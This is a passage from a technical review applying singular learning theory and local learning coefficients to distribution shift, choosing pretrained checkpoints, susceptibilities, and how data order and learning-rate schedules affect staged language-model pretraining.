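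As before, the expected loss on one more sample is the increase in free energy from adding it. The λ log n term contributes λ/n to this increase when the mixture is fixed. If the mixture shifts, the additional sample also changes the mixture, which changes the bounded term of the free energy by order 1/n, the same order as λ/n.

Linear regression through the origin makes this concrete. Let y = wx plus noise of variance 1, and let the mean square of the inputs be s₀ in training and s₁ in testing. The penalty after training is about ½ log(ns₀), or ½ log n + ½ log s₀. Adding a test sample raises it by about

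½ log(ns₀ + s₁) − ½ log(ns₀) ≈ s₁/(2ns₀)

The coefficient λ is ½ for both the training and test inputs, but the expected test error is (s₁/s₀)λ/n. If the test inputs are three times as large as the training inputs, the expected test error is 9λ/n.

*Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different* (Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2007) analyses this problem in a setting that includes singular models. It establishes an upper bound on the Bayesian prediction error and finds that lower-order terms that can otherwise be ignored become important under a shift. It also proposes a new variant of the free energy for choosing a model and its hyperparameters under a particular shift. A follow-up, *Experimental Bayesian Generalization Error of Non-regular Models under Covariate Shift* (Yamazaki and Watanabe, 2007), reports experiments that support the theory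 and observes that the model's basis functions matter a great deal in some cases.

For regular models, a matrix formula replaces the ratio s₁/s₀. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a lower bound on the error of any estimator that scales with the trace of I_T I_S⁻¹, where I_T and I_S are the Fisher information matrices for the test and training inputs. If the training information about two parameters is 1 and 0.01, and the test information is 1 for both, the trace is 101, compared with 2 without a shift. The formula does not apply at the singularities of a singular model, because I_S has no inverse there.

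A cruder bound does cover realizable singular models. If the test density is at most M times the training density at every input, the expected test error is at most M times the expected error on the training distribution. The latter is about λ/n, so the bound is about Mλ/n. Suppose one source produces all the inputs about code, and these make up 5 per cent of the training data and all of the test data. Then M = 20, and the bound 20λ/n equals λ divided by the number of code samples. In the example with K₁ = a² and K₂ = b², the bound for source two is 1/n₂, twice the actual error of 1/(2n₂).

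No finite M exists if testing includes inputs that never occur in training. Let y = ax₁ + bx₂ plus noise, with x₂ always zero in training. The coefficient λ for the training data is ½ because those data constrain only a. At test inputs with x₂ = 1, the error does not shrink with more training samples. A small λ on the training mixture can therefore mean that the training data do not constrain part of the model.

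Misspecification adds a further problem, because the best parameter then depends on the distribution of the inputs. If y = x² and the model is a line through the origin, the best slope by squared error is 1.50 for inputs uniform between 0 and 2, but 1.61 for inputs uniform between 1 and 2. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, explain that maximum likelihood is not consistent under such a shift unless each training sample is weighted by the ratio of test to training density. Elliott and colleagues used the same method for episodes from different versions of an agent. After weighting, the expected loss equals the test loss, so the test loss determines λ. Large weights also increase the fluctuations.

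### Choosing a pretrained model for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses a small downstream data set to adapt a network pretrained on a larger one. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, use free energy to predict which pretrained network will adapt best. The two-phase example kept both data sets in the posterior, but Munn and Wei use pretraining only to pick a neighbourhood in parameter space, and then ask how much of it suits the downstream task.

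Let K⁰ and K¹ be the pretraining and downstream losses, each measured as a divergence from the truth, and let m be the number of downstream samples. For a checkpoint w* that is a local minimum of K⁰, the downstream free energy is

−log ∫ exp(−mK¹(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ mK¹(w*¹) + λ¹ log m

The integral covers a ball around w*. The best downstream parameter in that ball is w*¹, and λ¹ is the local coefficient for the downstream loss. A low value means many nearby weights do well on the new task.

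Since developers may not know the downstream task in advance, Munn and Wei bound this quantity by one that depends on the pretraining distribution. They assume that λ¹ is at most the pretraining coefficient λ⁰, and that the downstream density of (x, y) is at most M times the pretraining density. They then state that

K¹(w*¹) + λ¹ (log m)/m ≤ MK⁰(w*) + D + λ⁰ (log m)/m

where D measures how far the distribution of y given x has changed. This suggests choosing the checkpoint with the smallest value of mMK⁰(w*) + λ⁰ log m. Suppose that one checkpoint has a pretraining loss higher by 0.01 but a coefficient lower by 20. With M = 4, it is the better choice for fewer than about 4,200 downstream samples. With M = 1, the limit is about 19,800.

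The proof is sound for covariate shift, where D = 0. In the realizable case, a finite M implies the assumption about the coefficients, for the same reason that a mixture's λ is at least as large as either source's. M depends strongly on how far the input distribution shifts. For normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 2 in pretraining and 1 downstream, M is 2.4 if the means differ by 1 and 9.0 if they differ by 3.

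If the distribution of y given x also changes, the inequality can fail. The proof replaces a density ratio with its maximum M inside an average of log-likelihood ratios, but those log-likelihood ratios can be negative. For example, suppose the pretraining data come from a fair coin, the downstream data come from a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, and the model's chance of heads is 0.4 − w². For both coins, the best parameter is w = 0 and λ is ½. Here K¹ = 0.551, K⁰ = 0.020, M = 1.8 and D = 0.368, so the inequality would require 0.551 to be at most 0.405.

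In their main experiment, Munn and Wei trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on 64 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned it on 20 other classes. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum to obtain 85 checkpoints. To estimate the pretraining free energy, they averaged the total training loss over SGLD samples near each checkpoint at β = 1/log n. The table shows how strongly this estimate and two earlier measures of a pretrained network correlate with accuracy after fine-tuning.

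| Measure on pretraining data | Correlation with accuracy, 20 classes | Correlation with accuracy, 5 classes and 5 images each |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy is the best predictor in both tests, by a wide margin when data are scarce. But the bound does not explain this success, because the downstream classes never occur in pretraining, which makes M infinite. Fine-tuning also starts with a new random output layer, while the theory assumes the old one is kept. The three training settings may affect transfer in ways unrelated to free energy. Munn and Wei note that they can link downstream free energy to prediction error only when the adaptation is Bayesian.

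### Susceptibilities

A developer may want to know what a slightly different mixture would do to a network that already exists. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, answer this for the posterior with a derivative that they call a susceptibility, after the response of a magnet to a weak external field. They move a share h of the data from the training distribution q to another distribution q′:

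q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

The population loss becomes L^h = (1 − h)L + hL′. For any function g of the weights, let ⟨g⟩_h be its average over a posterior proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL^h(w)). The susceptibility of g is

χ = (1/nβ) d⟨g⟩_h/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(g, L′ − L)

The covariance is over the original posterior. Differentiating the exponential gives a factor of −nβ(L′ − L), and differentiating the normalising constant subtracts the product of the averages. The formula requires only that the averages are finite on the parameter set and that the data distribution changes smoothly. It doesn't use the log n expansion, and the same posterior samples work for every q′.

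For example, let L = w²/2 and L′ = (w − 1)²/2, with a flat prior. The posterior mean at share h is h, so the susceptibility of w is 1/(nβ). The covariance gives the same answer, because L′ − L is ½ − w and the posterior variance of w is 1/(nβ).

Baker and colleagues take g to be the excess loss when only one component of the network, such as an attention head, may vary. Multiplied by nβ, its average is an LLC restricted to that component, so they describe the susceptibility as "a kind of" rate of change of the LLC. But the two can differ. If L = cw²/2 and L′ = 3cw²/2, λ is ½ for every mixture, while the susceptibility of the excess loss is −1/(nβ)². The susceptibility is nonzero because g still measures the excess under L. Measuring it under the mixture's loss adds a term that exactly cancels the change.

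The theoretical λ is a poor guide to small changes in the mixture, since it stays constant while all proportions are positive and can jump when a new source is added. Sampled estimates change gradually. With the settings Baker and colleagues use, nβ = 30 and a spring strength of γ = 300, adding a 10 per cent share of a source with loss b² to one with loss a² would raise the estimate by only about 0.003, although λ itself rises by ½.

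They applied the method to a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads, the design that Hoogland and colleagues used, and shifted its data towards code, legal opinions, patents and other parts of the Pile. They also computed a susceptibility for each token in its context. The average of these over q′ should reproduce the response to the whole shift. With a shift of 10 per cent, a plot of one against the other should have a slope of 10, and the measured slope was 9.8, with a correlation of 0.96. The relation is exact in theory, so this result tests only the sampling.

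The token values vary sensibly with context. For one head, the token "to" has a positive susceptibility as an ordinary word and a negative one inside mathematical typesetting commands. Across all tokens, one pattern that the heads largely share accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The next pattern separates the heads that continue a repeated sequence from the others, which agrees with earlier experiments that disabled heads one at a time. Baker and colleagues found this second pattern in all four training runs they examined, but it accounts for only 1.8 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second. They name the quality of the posterior sampling as the method's main limitation, and report costs per checkpoint of about $2,000 for models with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for models with 1.4 billion.

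Later work uses susceptibilities to plan changes in the data. *Patterning* (2026) uses them to relate a shift in the data to a change in the network's structure. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies them to reward models, which score a language model's answers. The perturbation in this case is a shift in the preference data.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested such a prediction by retraining. Their data were 16-by-16 grids in which each site is occupied with probability h, restricted to grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to predict the sites in order, using values of h spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.6. At some critical sites, given the grid so far, a path can be completed only if the site is occupied. The part of the susceptibility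 due to these sites was positive throughout and largest at small h. They inferred that sparser grids make the path rule easier to learn.

The researchers then retrained the network on mixtures tilted towards small or large h. Networks trained on a higher proportion of sparse grids learned to generate connected paths sooner, and those trained on a higher proportion of dense grids learned to do so later. This is better evidence than a correlation among existing checkpoints, because the researchers changed the mixture and observed the result. The result also goes beyond the formula, which covers small changes to the posterior around one checkpoint, not a new training run. The test involved one task and one family of mixtures, so it is unclear how often the same inference would work for text.

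## Curricula and staged pretraining of language models

Many developers now pretrain language models in stages, with a long first stage on broad web text and a short second stage, called mid-training, on a richer mixture of mathematics, code and reasoning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes such a run. The first stage covered 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science. The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, rose over 2,000 steps to 4 × 10⁻⁴, stayed there for most of the stage, and then decayed towards a minimum of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The second stage covered about 100 billion tokens in roughly 24,000 updates. Its learning rate fell linearly from a new peak of 2 × 10⁻⁴, five times the first stage's minimum. The developers trained on three variants of the second-stage mixture and averaged the resulting weights.

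Their second-stage data came from a collection that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had built for its own open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens from this collection, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens chosen to extend the context length.

Data proportions can also change within mid-training. *ZGCM-1* (2026) divides 600.51 billion mid-training tokens into three stages, with contexts of 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. Over these stages, the share of text replayed from pretraining falls from 13 to 9 per cent, while knowledge data rises from 10.5 to 14.2 per cent and agentic data (tool use and multi-step tasks) from 1.5 to 3.3 per cent. *MiniLingua* (2025) trains a small model for European languages and changes the mixture and the learning rate together. Over the last 10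 per cent of 715,000 steps, the learning rate falls linearly to zero and the mixture is 30 per cent high-quality data and 70 per cent web text.

About 1.4 per cent of Instella-MoE's training tokens came from its second stage. Those tokens would have the same influence on a Bayesian posterior wherever they came in the sequence. Developers put their best data last because they expect later data to have more influence in gradient-based training.

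### How gradient training depends on order

A model with one weight, w, shows the difference. The weight estimates the mean of 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones by gradient descent on the squared error, so each new number x changes w by η(x − w), where η is the learning rate. With normal noise and a flat prior, the Bayesian estimate is ½ whatever the order of the data. Gradient descent also gives ½ if η is 1/t at step t, because w is then the running average.

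With a constant η of 0.01, w ends above 0.999 if the ones come last and below 0.001 if they come first. If η instead falls linearly from 0.01 to zero, w ends at about 0.92 and 0.08, respectively. Decaying η therefore reduces the effect of order here but doesn't remove it.

The decay also changes which examples count most. An example seen u steps before the end of a run of T steps has a final influence of about

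(η₀u/T) exp(−η₀u²/(2T))

where η₀ is the initial learning rate. The first factor is the learning rate at that step, and the second is the fraction of the update that survives later ones. The influence is greatest at u = √(T/η₀), which is 447 steps before the end in this example. The last few examples have almost no effect.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) froze the final weights of several large language models and measured the loss on the training batches in their original order. Models whose learning rate stayed constant or decayed to a tenth of its peak strongly overfitted the end of the data. When the learning rate decayed linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end.

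*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests whether such a curve shows where good data should go. The researchers retrained models with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. Validation loss was lowest when these data were placed at the curve's lowest point. If the learning rate dropped abruptly, that point could come well before the end of training. The curve's shape depended on a timescale set jointly by the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so developers can predict the shape before training.

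Order can also have a permanent effect when the loss has several minima. Suppose two sources have losses (w² − 1)² − w and (w² − 1)² + w, so that their equal mixture has minima at −1 and +1. Gradient descent with small steps, starting from zero, moves right on source one and then settles at 0.84 on source two. The reverse order ends at −0.84. Further training on the mixture moves these solutions to +1 and −1, where they stay unless there is enough noise to cross the barrier at zero. A Bayesian posterior with a symmetric prior and equal numbers of samples from the two sources would give both minima the same weight in either order.

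### Random orders and separate stages

The order of training examples seems to matter little if every part of training has the same mixture of data. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five models with 124 million parameters on the same 5.1 billion tokens. Each run used a different random initialisation and shuffle, and made several passes over the data. After the first 1,000 of a million steps, the correlation between any two runs' losses on a million tokens of unseen text was always above 0.95. The researchers also cite earlier work which found that whether a model memorised an example did not depend on when the model saw it.

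Random reordering had little effect here, although a correlation of 0.95 still allows differences on individual tokens. This result does not cover curricula, which change the data distribution during training.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) studied a language model trained in separate stages. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with an invented alias, and divided the people into six groups. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on one group after another for five epochs each. Finally, they gave the model new questions about the aliases and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute.

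The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in training order. A linear classifier distinguished people in the first group from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for people it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group's average moved to the most recent end of the line. Training for more epochs on a group also moved its average in that direction, so a group's position on the line does not depend on time alone.

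They then trained for 30 more epochs on all six groups shuffled together. By the end, the model had seen every group 35 times, but the classifier's accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. With a more natural set of aliases and sentences, accuracy fell from about 80 to about 60 per cent. When the data were shuffled from the start, accuracy was 50 per cent, so the signal came from the order. Matching the groups on activation size and measures of the model's confidence did not remove the signal.

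An exact posterior computed from the same total data would not contain an order-dependent trace of this kind. The trace may have little effect on the model's predictions, however. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent creates no pressure to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the training objective. Singular models can encode such distinctions.

The trace was weaker for individual examples. When the two stages used different questions about the same people, the classifier identified a question's stage with only about 60 per cent accuracy, and mixed training removed this signal completely. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and artificial fine-tuning data, so they do not show that a model pretrained from scratch retains a similar trace of its mid-training.

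### Curricula and learning-rate decay

If late examples have more influence, sorting data from worst to best should improve a model, but earlier experiments mostly found small gains. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute the small gains to the learning rate, which is usually near zero by the time the model trains on the best data.

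They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text, either shuffled or sorted by an automatic quality score. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly reduced the loss on high-quality text. This advantage shrank as they made the learning-rate decay longer or deeper. When they reversed the sorting order and kept the rate constant, the loss rose during training.

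The results on eight standard tests are less regular. In the table, "averaged" means that Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the last six saved sets of weights, which reduces noise without making the updates smaller.

| Learning rate | Shuffled data | Sorted data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Constant, then decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
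| Constant, averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

Sorting helped most with averaging, as the proposed explanation predicts, but it also helped with cosine decay, where the explanation predicts little benefit. The effect of sorting varied between individual tests by more than these average gains. When the learning rate was held constant and then decayed, sorting lowered the score on one science test by 3.3 points and raised it on a general knowledge test by 0.8. The best sorted model beat the best shuffled one by only 0.39 points.

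The gain was larger in a two-phase run with ordinary web text first and better text second. Sorting the data within both phases and averaging checkpoints scored 1.20 points higher than shuffling the data and decaying the learning rate. Sorting only the second phase gave no gain (−0.04). In further runs, the best results came from combining averaging with a learning rate that fell to about a third of its peak. Some developers have adopted the method. *Puro-2B* (2026) sorted the data within each source, held the learning rate constant in a late continuation, and averaged six checkpoints.

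*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments that varied the two schedules separately. The researchers pretrained a model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which was mathematics (for example, 10 per cent). Some runs put all the mathematics in the last tenth of the continuation, and others started it earlier and mixed it with web text. The total amounts of mathematics and web text were the same in every case.

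When the learning rate decayed throughout the continuation, early mixing gave a lower final loss on mathematics. When the learning rate was constant, the ranking reversed, and putting all the mathematics at the end worked best. The reversal appeared at all three tested shares of mathematics and also in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks.

The total learning rate applied to the mathematics data explains much of this. If the rate falls linearly from η₀ to zero over T steps, data confined to the last tenth of the steps receive a total of 0.005η₀T, whereas the same data spread evenly over the whole continuation receive 0.05η₀T, ten times as much. With a constant rate, the total is 0.1η₀T in both cases.

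The researchers' theory uses a quadratic loss in which some directions matter only for mathematics. In such a direction, with curvature c, the initial excess loss shrinks by a factor exp(−2cR), where R is the total learning rate of the mathematics updates. For c = 1 and η₀T = 100, the late schedule leaves 37 per cent of this excess, and the evenly spread one leaves 0.005 per cent. With a constant learning rate, R is the same for both schedules. The late schedule then does better because mathematics updates also remove noise left by earlier training, and they remove the most when they all come at the end.

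This loss has one minimum, so the interaction does not depend on training getting stuck in different minima. Under decay, with further assumptions about the curvatures, the theory's best schedule starts with only web text, gradually raises the share of mathematics, and ends with only mathematics.

The researchers also varied when the decay began. In all 19 comparisons, the best choice was to introduce the mathematics at a high learning rate and decay it only over the last 10 to 40 per cent of the period containing mathematics. All these results concern the loss on mathematics. With a constant rate, or with decay starting when the mathematics was introduced, schedules that lowered this loss usually raised the loss on web text.

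*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) contains a smaller test that partly agrees. The developers compared two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10 per cent of training. When the rate had been constant until then, the curated data raised the score to 38.10, the best of the four runs. With cosine decay, the curated data lowered the score slightly. The developers conjecture that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt, but they had not yet tested this.

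### Abrupt changes as proportions vary

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount of knowledge a model acquires can change abruptly as either the share of knowledge-rich data or the size of the model gradually varies. It also relates the threshold frequency to model size by a power law.

Two mechanisms could produce a threshold. The first is the Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity. Suppose that storing a set of facts lowers the loss by 2 nats on each sample that needs one of them, and raises the learning coefficient by 1,000. If a share p of the n samples need these facts, storing them lowers the free energy when 2pn exceeds 1,000 log n. The threshold is about one sample in 100,000 for a billion samples and about one in 870,000 for ten billion, so with enough data the model would learn the facts at any fixed positive share.

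The second is limited capacity. Suppose the model can store either the facts or some patterns that save 0.01 nats on each of the remaining samples, but not both. The best parameter then changes when 2p = 0.01(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.5 per cent. More data would not lower this threshold, but a larger model could store both. A threshold that depends on model size therefore suggests limited capacity, although stopping training early could have a similar effect.

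### Measuring a network against chosen data

The LLC can help track what a network learns in each stage, but its value depends on the data used to measure it. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) made the choice of data explicit by allowing the loss to be computed on any reference distribution q′, whether or not the network trained on it. They also varied only the weights V of one component and held the rest fixed.

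Let vol(t) be the volume of settings of V, near the current one, whose loss on q′ is within t of the current loss. The refined coefficient is

λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂(vol(t/2)/vol(t)) as t → 0

If the volume shrinks as t^λ, halving t multiplies it by 2^(−λ), so the ratio of the two volumes gives λ. When V contains all the weights, λ is the data-refined LLC. Wang and colleagues estimate λ with the same SGLD procedure as the ordinary LLC, but draw the batches from q′. If only one component may vary, they also project each step onto V.

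They applied this to the two-layer transformer that Hoogland and colleagues had studied, in which two attention heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the context. On the training distribution, these heads had nearly identical coefficients at the end of training. On code from GitHub, one had a clearly higher coefficient, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code.

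Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing each head's output with its average and finding the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. The curves on code also suggested that this head developed several thousand steps after the other, and a separate measure of how much the model gained from earlier context was consistent with this.

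Wang and colleagues also used text distributions defined by a simpler one-layer transformer. The coefficients of some first-layer heads fell when measured on these distributions, relative to their values on ordinary text. They inferred that these heads had stopped storing simple word patterns and had begun to help later heads with more complex patterns, such as matching nested brackets. Experiments that blocked the path between the heads supported this.

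The training mixture stayed fixed in this work, and only the reference data changed. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of two estimates more than the values themselves.

*Patterning* (2026) works in the reverse direction, using susceptibilities to choose data that will produce a desired structure. For example, suppose that adding a unit of code raises a measure of head A by 2 and of head B by 1, and that adding a unit of legal text raises them by 0.5 and 1. If the responses are linear, adding two thirds of a unit of code and removing two thirds of a unit of legal text would raise A by 1 and leave B unchanged. This calculation applies to small changes near one set of weights, and in a real curriculum those weights also depend on the order of the data and the learning rate. In the retraining experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues, sparser grids led networks to learn a path rule sooner,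 which is evidence that such a prediction can hold over a full training run.

### What an LLC can mean during a curriculum

When the data mixture changes, an LLC measured on the current training data can change even if the weights do not. In the earlier example with excess losses a² and b², λ was ½ on either source alone and 1 on their mixture. For weights at a = b = 0, the measured LLC would double if the reference data switched from one source to the mixture at a stage boundary, although the network had learned nothing new.

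Training loss can also fall because the data changed, not because the model learned. MiniLingua's training loss dropped sharply in the final stage, which its developers attribute to the high-quality data being easier to predict. To separate these effects, researchers can measure every checkpoint on the same sets of web text, code and mathematics, with the same context length and sampler settings.

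Even with a fixed reference, weights tuned to one stage may not minimise the loss on another. Suppose that the first stage leaves a weight at 0 and the reference loss is (w − 1)²/2. With nβ = 30 and a spring strength of 300, the settings that Baker and colleagues used, the estimated learning coefficient is −2.6. The estimate is negative because the sampler moves towards 1, where the loss is lower than at the starting point. A learning coefficient cannot be negative, so the problem is at least detectable in this case.

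A smaller mismatch is harder to notice. With these settings, the estimate is 0.019 if the reference minimum is at 0.1, while the correct minimum would give 0.045. In a large network, many such errors could lower the total without making it negative. A rise in the estimate after a change of stage might therefore mean that the network has moved closer to a minimum for the reference data, while the complexity of what it has learned has stayed the same.

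Learning-rate decay is another confound. Yano et al. (2026), in *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that decay leads models into sharper minima. With the same sampler settings, raising the curvature of a direction from 1 to 10 would increase its contribution to the estimated learning coefficient from 0.045 to 0.25 without changing the theoretical coefficient. Many developers change the mixture and lower the learning rate together, so a single run cannot separate the two effects. Four continuations from one checkpoint, one for each combination of old or new data with or without decay, could separate them. Ai2 released five open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their intermediate checkpoints and training code (*Introducing Olmicro*, November 2026), which makes such experiments easier.

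These measurements show how much a chosen loss rises when a sampler perturbs the weights, so they are useful even without the free energy theorem. Researchers can compute them for any network, however it was trained, and compare checkpoints or components under the same settings. They can then test what the comparison suggests by disabling a component or retraining on different data, as Wang and colleagues and Hitchcock and colleagues did.

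The theorem would be needed to interpret the estimate as the coefficient of log n, or to infer how much of the posterior lies near the trained weights. It cannot explain why training on the same data in a different order produces a different network, because the total free energy is the same for both orders. The local formula could compare the regions around the two networks if each were at a local minimum of the loss on all the data, but a network that has just finished a stage of training only on mathematics is unlikely to be at such a minimum.

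### Data that the model generates

In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on its own answers and the rewards they receive, so each update also changes the data that come next. A fixed reference for the LLC must therefore specify both the prompts and the source of the answers, such as one saved version of the model. The reweighting used by Elliott and colleagues gives a common reference for episodes from different versions. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) shows that the path of such training can matter even when its endpoints are fixed. Every run gradually reduced the number of tokens the model could use for reasoning, from the same initial budget to the same final one. Reducing the budget only every 300 steps gave 86.8 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which was about as good as or slightly better than the other schedules. On the harder MATH500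 problems, this schedule reached only 9.8 per cent and did worse than faster ones. The budget affected both the rewards and the model's answers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of data order.
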